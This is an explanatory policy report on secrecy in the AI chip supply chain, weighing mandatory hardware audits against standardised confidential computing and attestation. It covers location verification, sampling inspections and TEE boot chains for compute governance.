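# Mandatory audits of AI chips and standardised confidential computing as answers to secrecy in hardware supply

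## What is hidden about AI chips, and the two proposed remedies

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Chips from one American company, Nvidia, provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip production and ownership from company accounts and other public records. Data centres house AI chips in very large numbers, and governments now treat the chips as strategic goods. Yet buyers, regulators and rival states often cannot tell what a given chip contains, what software controls it, where it has gone or what it computes.

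Two remedies recur in the policy literature. A mandatory audit would oblige the maker or owner of a chip to let an independent inspector check it. Confidential computing, a set of security features already present in some recent chips, would let a chip produce signed evidence about itself without exposing the data it processes. A common standard would let outsiders interpret that evidence whichever company made the chip. Advocates sometimes also claim that everyone will remain uncertain without both remedies. Whether that is true depends on who lacks which information, which in turn depends on the route a chip takes from the design office to the data centre.

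### The route from design to use

Nvidia designs the circuits of its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and writes their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. It signs the firmware with a key that it keeps. Only Nvidia holds the full description of what the chip is supposed to contain. Other designers share the work. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU, Google's own accelerator, while Marvell and Alchip help Amazon with its Trainium chips, so at least two companies hold design knowledge for those products.

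Nvidia hands the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, which prints it onto silicon wafers roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships. TSMC therefore has first-hand knowledge, which Nvidia lacks, of what the factory actually put on the wafer. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90% of fabrication at the most advanced process nodes. Its share of all contract chipmaking is lower, but reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

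An AI chip package combines a logic die, which does the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC joins the two in a packaging step called CoWoS about eight weeks before shipment, and Epoch AI describes that capacity too as essentially under TSMC's control. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. A buyer concerned about what is inside the package therefore has to consider at least three companies.

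Packaging and memory production are better places to count AI chips than wafer fabrication. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply (by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most HBM and CoWoS packages go into AI chips, while most advanced wafers go into other products, such as phones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are relevant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, as well as the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. It also acknowledges that China has an emerging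 supply chain of its own, to which outside inspectors could not assume they would have access.

Outsiders currently have to estimate even the number of chips made. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates between year-end figures from the trade press. Companies report revenue by business segment, not by chip, so Epoch estimates chip numbers by dividing revenue by estimated prices. The estimates have wide uncertainty intervals and depend on assumptions about yields and inventories that only the manufacturers could confirm.

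After packaging, chips can reach their final users by several routes. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to 25 January 2026, distinguishes direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through direct customers. The direct group includes board makers, distributors, server manufacturers and system integrators as well as cloud companies and AI developers. Two unnamed direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in revenue. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the two largest anonymous buyers in an earlier filing might not be the final users of the chips.

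Nvidia breaks its revenue down by the location of its customers' headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. It estimates that 76% of data-centre purchases by customers based in Taiwan, where many servers are made, went to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia may have better records in private, but a reader of its accounts can learn little about where the remaining 24% went.

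The servers then go into racks, the racks into clusters and the clusters into data centres. Public data show who owns most of the chips at this stage, but not where most of them are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), with Google alone at about a quarter, and just over 5% to Chinese companies. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports from the same data that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company. Another 1.12 million belonged to unspecified Chinese customers, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known firms and unknown holders. Only 15% of the total were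 in identified buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives its world total of around 20 million in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, so the number of physical chips differs. The 15% comes from a survey of sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources, and a wider search would find more.

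The last stage is use, and the chips' user is often not their owner. Of the five American giants, only Meta is not a major cloud company, and Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all their computing power from cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the records that providers already keep for billing and fraud detection: type of accelerator, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth. Only the customer knows the code and the data. When a company runs chips on its own premises, no outsider has even the billing records.

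### Four unknowns

What a chip contains matters most to buyers who distrust its maker or the maker's government. They fear a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to the circuitry during design or manufacture, or a backdoor, which is a hidden function that gives someone unauthorised access or control. A Trojan may only make the chip fail on a chosen date, without giving anyone access, and a backdoor can sit in firmware without any change to the circuits. A backdoor can also be part of a chip's intended design. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the American think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip had a built-in backdoor that let officials read private data. Governments have since raised similar suspicions about AI chips. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason not to disclose what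 their chips contain, because the circuit layout and manufacturing recipe are among their most valuable trade secrets, and a competitor who obtained them could save years of work.

Firmware poses a different difficulty because it can change after delivery, so inspecting a chip reveals little about later updates. Firmware also affects what anyone can learn about the chip's work. Nvidia's H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, but Ansari points out that software reaches them through firmware interfaces and that Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Buyers want to know that the firmware is the version the maker released, and a foreign state also wants to know that this version is harmless. Makers keep the code closed to protect their investment, and can argue that publishing it would reveal flaws to attackers before owners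 had patched them. That argument has limits, since open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra exist for the root of trust, the key and circuitry on which all of a chip's later proofs depend, and some proposals for governance hardware recommend them.

The third gap, knowing where a chip is and who holds it, is mainly a problem for regulators. Export controls depend on this information, but according to CNAS, neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably find out who has a chip once it has left the country. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but setting up a shell company that is not yet listed takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. This leads to diversion, in which a legally sold chip moves to a place or user that no authority approved. Smugglers have done this on a commercial scale. Honest owners also have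 reasons to keep this information private. Customers expect suppliers to keep their purchases confidential, and a map of data centres would help a thief or an enemy. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, calls this the transparency-security trade-off, because simple facts about location or capacity can reveal strategic ones.

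Rival states care more about what the chips compute, since the same cluster can simulate the climate or train a weapon-relevant model. So do regulators whose rules apply above a certain amount of training computation. In the jurisdictions that Ansari reviewed (the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom), no authority had an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report. Classifiers that use indirect signals (power, bandwidth and processor activity) have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. The case for secrecy is strongest for workloads, because the data may be medical records or bank transactions and the model may have been very expensive to develop. Requiring full disclosure of the workload would harm people who had done nothing wrong.

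### The two remedies

In an audit, an outside inspector might, depending on the terms, open sample chips and compare them with the design, read firmware source code, match serial numbers in a data centre to sales records, or go through the logs of a training run. In principle, an audit can address all four unknowns, and it is the only one of the two remedies that directly examines what is physically in the chip. But somebody has to show the inspector trade secrets and trust that they will go no further, and rival states may not find an inspector they both accept. An audit also covers only the items examined, as they were on the day of the visit, so any conclusion about other items or other times is an inference.

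Confidential computing obtains the evidence from the chip itself. It runs programs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. The chip computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the firmware, software or settings loaded on it, and signs the result with a key that traces back to its root of trust. This signed report is called an attestation. A remote party compares its measurements with reference values, the published measurements of approved versions, and can repeat the check as often as it likes without entering the building or seeing the data. Two parties who distrust each other could also agree on a program, each supply private inputs and learn only the output. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this possible with the most recent chips.

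| Unknown | What an audit can contribute | What confidential computing can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| What the chip contains | Comparison of samples with the design, if the maker discloses it | Proof that the chip holds a genuine key; nothing about hidden circuitry |
| What firmware it runs | Review of the code and of the maker's signing process | Repeated proof of which version is running |
| Where it is and who holds it | A count on site, checked against sales records | A proven identity; an approximate place if verifiers also time the chip's signed replies; nothing about legal ownership |
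| What it computes | Logs and interviews after the event | Proof of which program ran, for work done inside a TEE |

The weakness of the right-hand column is that every entry assumes a trustworthy chip. If someone altered the circuit that computes the measurements, or copied the signing key at the factory, a false report could carry a valid signature and the remote party would accept it. The usual threat model for confidential computing excludes attacks on chip manufacture and sophisticated physical attacks on the finished chip. Physical attacks matter here because the party under suspicion usually has the machine in its own building. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security hardware do not typically design it to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and the UN board doubts that its confidentiality would hold against every state.

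The best argument for wanting both remedies starts from the UN board's view that rivals would need multilateral audits of the hardware and software before they could be confident that no secret backdoor existed. After that, they could rely on attestations for the daily checks that no inspectorate has the staff to do. But even without either remedy, Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power to its owners, and the board also lists other methods, including software audit trails, whistleblower protection and jointly built neutral data centres. Little uncertainty remains about what the largest American companies own, but much remains about what the chips contain and what users run on them.

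Several kinds of evidence bear on how far either remedy would reduce this secrecy. Design studies assess whether a mechanism could work under stated assumptions about the attacker. Ansari's study grades 20 hardware mechanisms from the published literature and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Laboratory tests address narrower questions, and although one successful attack can refute a security claim, no number of failed attacks can prove it. The field record of seizures, prosecutions and accusations shows what has happened, but it is biased because it omits undetected shipments. Statutes establish what companies must do but not whether they comply. Where tests have not been done, the evidence is expert judgement. For hardware verification between states, the estimates reported by the UN board range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

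## Design studies: what a mandatory audit would check

Published designs for auditing AI chips cover six things: the chip's identity, its place in an inventory, its location, its circuitry, its firmware and the work it does. These checks need different evidence from different parties, and an operator could pass several while cheating on the others. Ansari judges that governments could physically inspect data centres today, but also cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues, who do not consider the top level feasible yet. That level adds short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. Getting an inspector into the building is much easier than establishing what the machines inside are and what they have been doing.

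### Identity, count and custody

An audit would first check each chip's identity, because every other finding has to attach to a particular chip. A serial number is weak evidence, since anyone can copy it from one label to another. A device key is stronger evidence. It is a secret number that the maker fuses into the chip at the factory, as Nvidia does with the H100. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the maker's list of genuine keys. The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless. This check requires the owner to let the inspector's number reach the chip and the maker to supply the list.

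A valid signature proves that whatever answered holds the key, but it may not have come from the original chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access may be able to extract the key and use an ordinary computer to answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of the hardware itself. Their proof of concept re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were too small to show how often two chips among several hundred thousand would look alike. Somebody would also have to record every chip's fingerprint before the chip left trusted hands.

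Once inspectors can tell chips apart, they can count them. As in nuclear material accounting, the chips present at the last audit, plus those received since, minus those sold or scrapped, should equal the chips now on site, and the owner has to explain any shortfall. Ansari describes a registry that would follow each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, and rates it as a near-term possibility that needs engineering but no fundamental research. Tracking would be easier because so few plants make such chips.

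The records for such a registry are spread among many companies. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each sale between the maker and the final user is an opportunity for smuggling. If a reseller keeps no records, the registry can show only that the chip left the distributor. A mandate would therefore have to bind the intermediaries as well as the maker and the owner.

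Even when the inventory balances, the owner may hold unregistered chips or run an undeclared second site, and chips can leave after an inspector has counted them. Trade statistics help a little. Ansari cites work by Ramli that uses customs data to identify shadow supply chains and the countries they run through, though this is evidence about flows of goods rather than any particular chip.

### Location from signal delay

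CSET's study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five ways to locate a chip: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS satellites, the networks to which the chip connects, or the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return. The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged that only physical inspection and the timed signal, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

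The other methods failed on security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an operator could stage a video walkthrough or generate one with AI. GPS gives a more precise position than a timed signal, but a GPS device only receives signals, so whoever controls its surroundings can feed it false ones.

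The timed check relies on a physical limit. A trusted server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance d twice, so 2d cannot exceed ct, where c is the speed of light in vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Hence

d ≤ 150t km.

Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so on an ordinary network a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to only about 100 km. Cables also take detours and routers add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than either figure suggests. A verifier facing an adversary should still use 150 km, because microwave links carry signals through air at almost the vacuum speed.

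If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 5 ms, it is at most 750 km away, and probably less than 500. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 ms at the speed of light in vacuum and about 26 ms through fibre. The 5 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but the chip could still be anywhere within a circle of 750 km around the landmark. Replies to several landmarks narrow its location to the area where their circles overlap, but not to a point.

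An operator can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply arrive early. This suits a regulator who wants proof that a chip is not in a forbidden country. A slow reply proves nothing by itself, since a congested network would cause the same delay. Processing inside the chip also adds uncertainty. If signing the reply takes an unpredictable 2 ms, the verifier cannot subtract that time, and the radius of the circle in which the chip could be grows by 300 km.

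The bound on the chip's location holds only while the key stays inside the chip. Someone who copied the key to a computer in Singapore could run the chip in Shenzhen and pass every test, which is why Tee and Happel want fingerprints.

Two published accuracy figures differ partly because one is a median and the other a best case, so both can be right. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) supporting a bill to require location verification, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying a Tech Times account of CSET's research, gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best. In fibre, 20 miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so such precision probably needs a nearby landmark and a quiet network. Even then,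 the check cannot reliably separate neighbouring data centres. Country-level accuracy, which FAI claims is near-perfect, must also fall close to borders, such as the one between Singapore and Johor in Malaysia, which are separated only by a narrow strait.

The timed check would be inexpensive. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, estimates that a software-only scheme using several dozen landmarks would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites earlier research which found that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. It also quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, who doubts that the necessary firmware update would be much work for Nvidia. However, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control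 battleground*, two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, called the bill's tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

CSET's comparison is the most systematic. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspection did not outperform the timed check in any scenario. This result is unlikely to depend on one poorly chosen assumption, although a simulation can vary only the quantities its builders included. Feldgoise himself told Tavenner that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

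He would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. IAPS also suggests using timed checks first and visiting when something looks wrong. It adds that timed checks offer little during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has deployed the chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia already plans to combine timed checks with physical inspections for foreign cloud providers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could also lighten their compliance work by using location reports as evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted entities.

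A chip in a permitted location may still have a prohibited user. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might run regional cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. It also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would require vast infrastructure. The cost estimates count against that argument, but they don't address the problem of identifying who uses the chip.

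### Circuitry and firmware

An inspector needs the approved design and a picture of the finished chip to check its circuitry. The designer holds the design as source text, written in a hardware description language, that specifies how the circuit should behave. The inspector gets the picture by stripping a sample chip layer by layer and photographing each layer under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the owner has to give it up. The contract manufacturer may also have to cooperate, because it holds the final layout and the masks used to print it.

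In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list among the open research problems how to decide whether a scanned layout matches the design text. Software tools turn the text into a layout, and the same text can produce many different arrangements of transistors. The inspector would therefore have to recover the circuit from the photographs, which for an H100 means 80 billion transistors, and then show that it does what the text specifies and nothing else. Comparing the photographs with the maker's final layout file would be far easier, but it would miss a Trojan inserted between the text and the layout, because the Trojan would appear in both the file and the photographs.

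Even with better microscopes, a match would show only that the factory built the approved design, which may itself have a backdoor, as the Clipper chip's did. The match would cover only the chip that the inspector destroyed, not those still running. The memory stacks in the same package come from other companies, which would have to open their own designs.

Firmware is easier to compare because every copy of a given version should be identical bit for bit. The inspector measures the firmware on the chip and compares the result with the reference values for approved versions. The owner only has to let the inspector read the device. To check whether an approved version deserves its approval, the inspector needs access to the maker's source code. The inspector must also be able to compile that code and confirm that it produces exactly the file the maker signed. Otherwise the maker could show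 the inspector clean source code and ship something else.

Ansari expects commercial evaders to work mostly at this level, by modifying firmware where the chip's start-up checks are weak. The defences (signed firmware, and a chip that refuses to start anything unsigned) already exist in some form on the H100. But a correct measurement shows only the firmware's state when it is taken. An operator with a day's warning could reload the approved version, pass the audit and then restore the modified one. An altered circuit could also falsify the measurement, so confidence in the firmware depends on confidence in the circuitry, which is harder to get.

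### Declared and actual use

The last check compares what operators declare with what their chips do. In Baker and colleagues' account, the inspector verifies that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. To check for undeclared work, the inspector must account for all the capacity in known data centres, then rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

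A verifier can check declared training by repeating some of it. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training and records which data was used between them. The verifier picks a snapshot, repeats the computation from there and checks whether it arrives at the next one. Shavit added a safeguard for regulators, in which the chip's firmware would hash the snapshots during training so that the developer could not change the training history later. Baker and colleagues note that somebody still has to develop tests for code and data that a developer has designed to go undetected when only part of the training is repeated.

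To find undeclared work in a known data centre, an inspector compares the operations the operator declares with the number the chips are estimated to have performed. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40% of that peak for 30 days. They perform about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the operator declares jobs that add up to this total, nothing seems to be missing. But if the chips really ran at 44%, they performed another 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice the 5.8 × 10²³ used to train BLOOM, a large open language model of 2022, and an inspector who assumed 40% would not notice. The inspector therefore has to know fairly precisely how efficiently a given job can run and how much power it should draw, which Baker and colleagues list among the work still to be done.

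All of these checks require the developer to open its training records and the data-centre operator to open its power and network readings. When a cloud company rents out the chips, the developer and the operator are different organisations, so an audit duty that bound only the chips' owner would not cover the training records. Even a complete account of every known site would not rule out training spread over many small ones. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier models.

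### How many chips to test

No inspectorate can open every chip, and the owner of a data centre would have nothing left if it did. Inspectors have to take samples. Suppose someone has altered a share p of the chips, and a test catches an altered chip with probability s. A chip drawn at random leads to a detection with probability ps, because it must be an altered one and the test must then notice. It leads to none with probability 1 − ps, and n chips in a row lead to none with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore about

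1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, an inspector has to test at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps) randomly chosen chips, where p is the share of chips that are altered and s is the chance that the test catches an altered chip. For small ps, this is close to 3/(ps). If p is 1% and the test is perfect, the inspector needs 299 chips. If the test catches only half of the altered chips, the inspector needs 598.

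| Share of chips altered | Chips needed if the test always works (s = 1) | Chips needed if s = 0.5 | Chips needed if s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The formula does not include fleet size, so a sample of 299 chips works equally well for a fleet of 50,000 or 5 million. Small fleets need a smaller sample because the inspector does not test the same chip twice. If ten chips in a fleet of 1,000 are altered, an inspector with a perfect test needs to sample 258.

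Fleet size still matters because it affects how many chips a cheat could alter without being caught. If an audit samples 299 chips and its test is perfect, a cheat who wants at least an even chance of escaping detection can alter only about 0.23% of the fleet. In a fleet of 100,000, that is about 230 chips, well below the thousands that concern Baker and colleagues. In a national stock of 5 million, it is about 11,600, which is enough to be a concern. A sample large enough for one company may therefore be far too small for a country.

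The value of s needs care because the formula treats misses as independent. If the same Trojan sits in every altered chip, a microscope that cannot resolve it in the first chip will not resolve it in the five-hundredth either. If there is an even chance that the test can see this Trojan at all, sampling 598 chips gives a detection probability of just under 50%, not 95%, and another thousand chips would add almost nothing. Only a different kind of test would help. How often imaging catches real alterations has to be measured in the laboratory.

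False alarms are also a problem. A test that wrongly flags 1% of good chips will flag about three on average in a clean sample of 299, and has a 95% chance of flagging at least one. Before accusing anyone, inspectors would then need a second, slower examination, probably with the maker's help.

All these numbers depend on an altered chip being as likely as any other to enter the sample. This is no longer true if the operator chooses the chips or can guess which hall the inspector will visit. An operator who keeps four-fifths of the altered chips out of reach lowers p from 1% to about 0.2%, and a sample of 299 then has a 45% chance of finding one. If the operator keeps all of them out of reach, no sample is large enough. The inspector therefore has to draw the serial numbers at random from a complete register and disclose them as late as possible.

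Short notice of an inspection helps some checks more than others. An operator cannot quickly remove thousands of chips from their racks, and doing so would leave a gap in the power records. But reloading firmware may take only minutes, and stopping a job takes seconds, so even an unannounced visit comes too late to catch these changes. To check firmware and jobs, the inspector has to rely on records that the operator could not have edited.

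### Where the designs place their trust

Since no single check settles much, the published schemes combine several. They differ mainly in what the parties finally have to trust.

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, propose relying on six layers, any one of which could verify compliance if fully built. The first uses security features inside the AI chips. Two more use separate devices. Network taps intercept data passing between chips, and analogue sensors record quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. A state that distrusts the chips could fit taps and sensors around those already installed without first checking every accelerator against its design, but someone would still have to audit the taps.

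Six layers are appealing because they could fail independently. If each had an independent, even chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which seems fair for a sensor and a whistleblower. It is more doubtful for the layers that rely on people, because a government that can frighten staff into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. Baker and colleagues think these personnel layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much is unclear. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress on the problems the paper lists.

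*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, instead concentrates trust in a small amount of hardware that rivals check together. In one scheme, the parties install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where the sensitive computations run while preserving privacy. The sampling problem then becomes much more manageable, because a simple device made for this one purpose need not contain trade secrets, whereas rivals cannot expect Nvidia to give them the design of its latest accelerator. Both sides could read the device's design, pick units at random and take them apart.

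The Oxford Martin scheme also starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work. On these assumptions, they judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. This forecast depends on engineering work, most of which has yet to be done, and assumes that rivals would cooperate in building the shared centre.

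Ansari demands less of the hardware, arguing that it is enough if tampering leaves evidence. Much of the policy debate instead treats tamper-proofing as a yes-or-no property, as if a chip were either impossible to alter or useless for governance. Ansari supports the lower requirement by separating three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to evade costs or reporting will mostly attack firmware and software, and existing techniques can in principle deal with these attacks. Well-funded non-state groups can go further with commercial equipment, for example by inferring a key from the chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks a licence. States can edit circuits with a focused ion beam, but only one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands.

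Against the first two, the hardware has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state, it has to ensure that inspections, cross-sections of sample chips or discrepancies in the registry can later expose tampering. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounting for nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental sampling, but cannot itself disable a facility.

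The argument fits the sampling formula well as long as the tampering is done by hand. Altering chips one by one is expensive, and a cheat has to keep it rare to escape detection. But Ansari regards a compromised supply chain as the more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted at the design, foundry or packaging stage can spread through an entire production run. In that case p is 100%, and even a test that works only half the time would need no more than five chips, provided that its misses were independent. The difficulty lies in the test itself, because when every chip carries the same alteration, the inspector has no clean chip for comparison and must again match photographs against a design. Evidence of tampering is also of no use on a smuggled chip that inspectors never see again.

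### Trade secrets

How well these designs can keep trade secrets from the inspectors depends on the check.

Identity, count and location reveal nothing about a chip's design, but they show how many chips a company has and where. Ansari mentions one safeguard, the anonymised pings of the FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee). In this proposed design, a second processor in a sealed enclosure monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. A landmark operator could also tell the regulator only whether a chip had passed, without sharing the timings.

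For workloads, the main safeguard is to keep the inspector away from the data. Shavit suggested that the developer and verifier run the checks on a neutral cluster they both trust. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would in theory make such a cluster unnecessary, but Shavit found them too inefficient for computations of this size. The shared data centre of Harack and colleagues would serve the same purpose as the neutral cluster, and Baker and colleagues likewise want small clusters that the parties can secure together. Baker and colleagues would also limit verification to uses of thousands of chips, vet the taps and sensors extensively, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These precautions address much of the objection, but a cluster that handles several developers' models would be an attractive target for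 thieves. Ansari thinks some conflict will always remain, because each method of protecting privacy weakens the proof somewhat.

Circuitry is the hardest case. In principle, a trusted cluster could compare the photographs with the design files and report only whether they match. But nobody has yet written the matching program, and a person would have to look at the layout after every mismatch, including false alarms. A maker could instead use an open design for the root of trust alone, as Petrie and colleagues recommend for the FlexHEG's monitoring processor. The remaining circuits could then stay secret, but the audit would not check them for Trojans, and buyers would still have to trust the maker about most of the chip.

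## Design studies: how confidential computing works and what a standard would fix

Attestation also requires customers to trust the chip's maker, but they need to trust whoever runs the machine much less. On an ordinary cloud server, the operating system, the provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers) can read data while the processor works on it. A TEE stops these programs from reading the data, and attestation lets the customer confirm this before sending anything.

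The vocabulary for such checks comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. An attester, in this case the chip, produces signed evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, and a relying party acts on the result. The maker usually supplies the reference values and also endorses the chip, vouching for its ability to measure itself and sign correctly. RFC 9334 is informational. It defines the parties and their messages but specifies no protocol for exchanging them, so two chipmakers can both follow it and still each produce reports that the other's software cannot read.

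### One session, from the factory to the released key

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented Nvidia H100 in a foreign data centre. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are already encrypted on the data centre's disks. The company holds the decryption key and will release it only to a machine that passes attestation.

Confidential computing relies on a private device key that each GPU receives during manufacture. Either the factory generates the key on separate equipment and copies it onto the chip, or the chip generates its own. If the factory copies it, the key exists outside the chip for a time. The IETF warns that this leads to a regress, because the equipment that protects the key in transit needs its own keys, which must also have been installed securely. The problem is smaller if the chip generates the key and never releases the private half. Even then,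 the factory has to make sure that the public half it certifies came from that chip, or an attacker could get the maker to endorse a key that the attacker controls. The IETF describes these dangers but prescribes no factory procedure.

When the server starts, the GPU checks and measures its firmware. The check, called secure boot, blocks firmware the maker has not signed. The measurements go into a later report, produced by a process called attestation. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot and attestation have different weak points. Secure boot needs only the maker's public key, which must be impossible to overwrite but need not be secret. Attestation needs a private key inside the chip, and anyone who obtains that key can forge reports.

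Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, sign reports with a separate attestation key rather than directly with the device key. According to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), a design for running AI confidentially on rented machines, the GPU derives this attestation key from measurements during each boot, then signs its public half with the device key to link the two.

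Each stage of the boot measures the next, but nothing measures the first, so attestation needs a root of trust. The IETF uses this term for components about which the device produces no evidence, so the maker has to vouch for them. A root in circuitry is harder to alter than one in firmware, but the maker cannot patch mistakes in it. Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, holds the device's identity, measures the first firmware and signs the results. Makers can build it into their own processors but don't have to, and it covers only this part of the chip.

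The H100 also depends on a CPU in the same server, which prepares the work and sends it over PCI Express, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The CPU therefore needs a TEE too. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide one as a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read. The CPU and GPU establish a shared key through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. The data pass through bounce buffers, areas of ordinary memory where one side writes encrypted data for the other to read. This step makes transfers somewhat slower.

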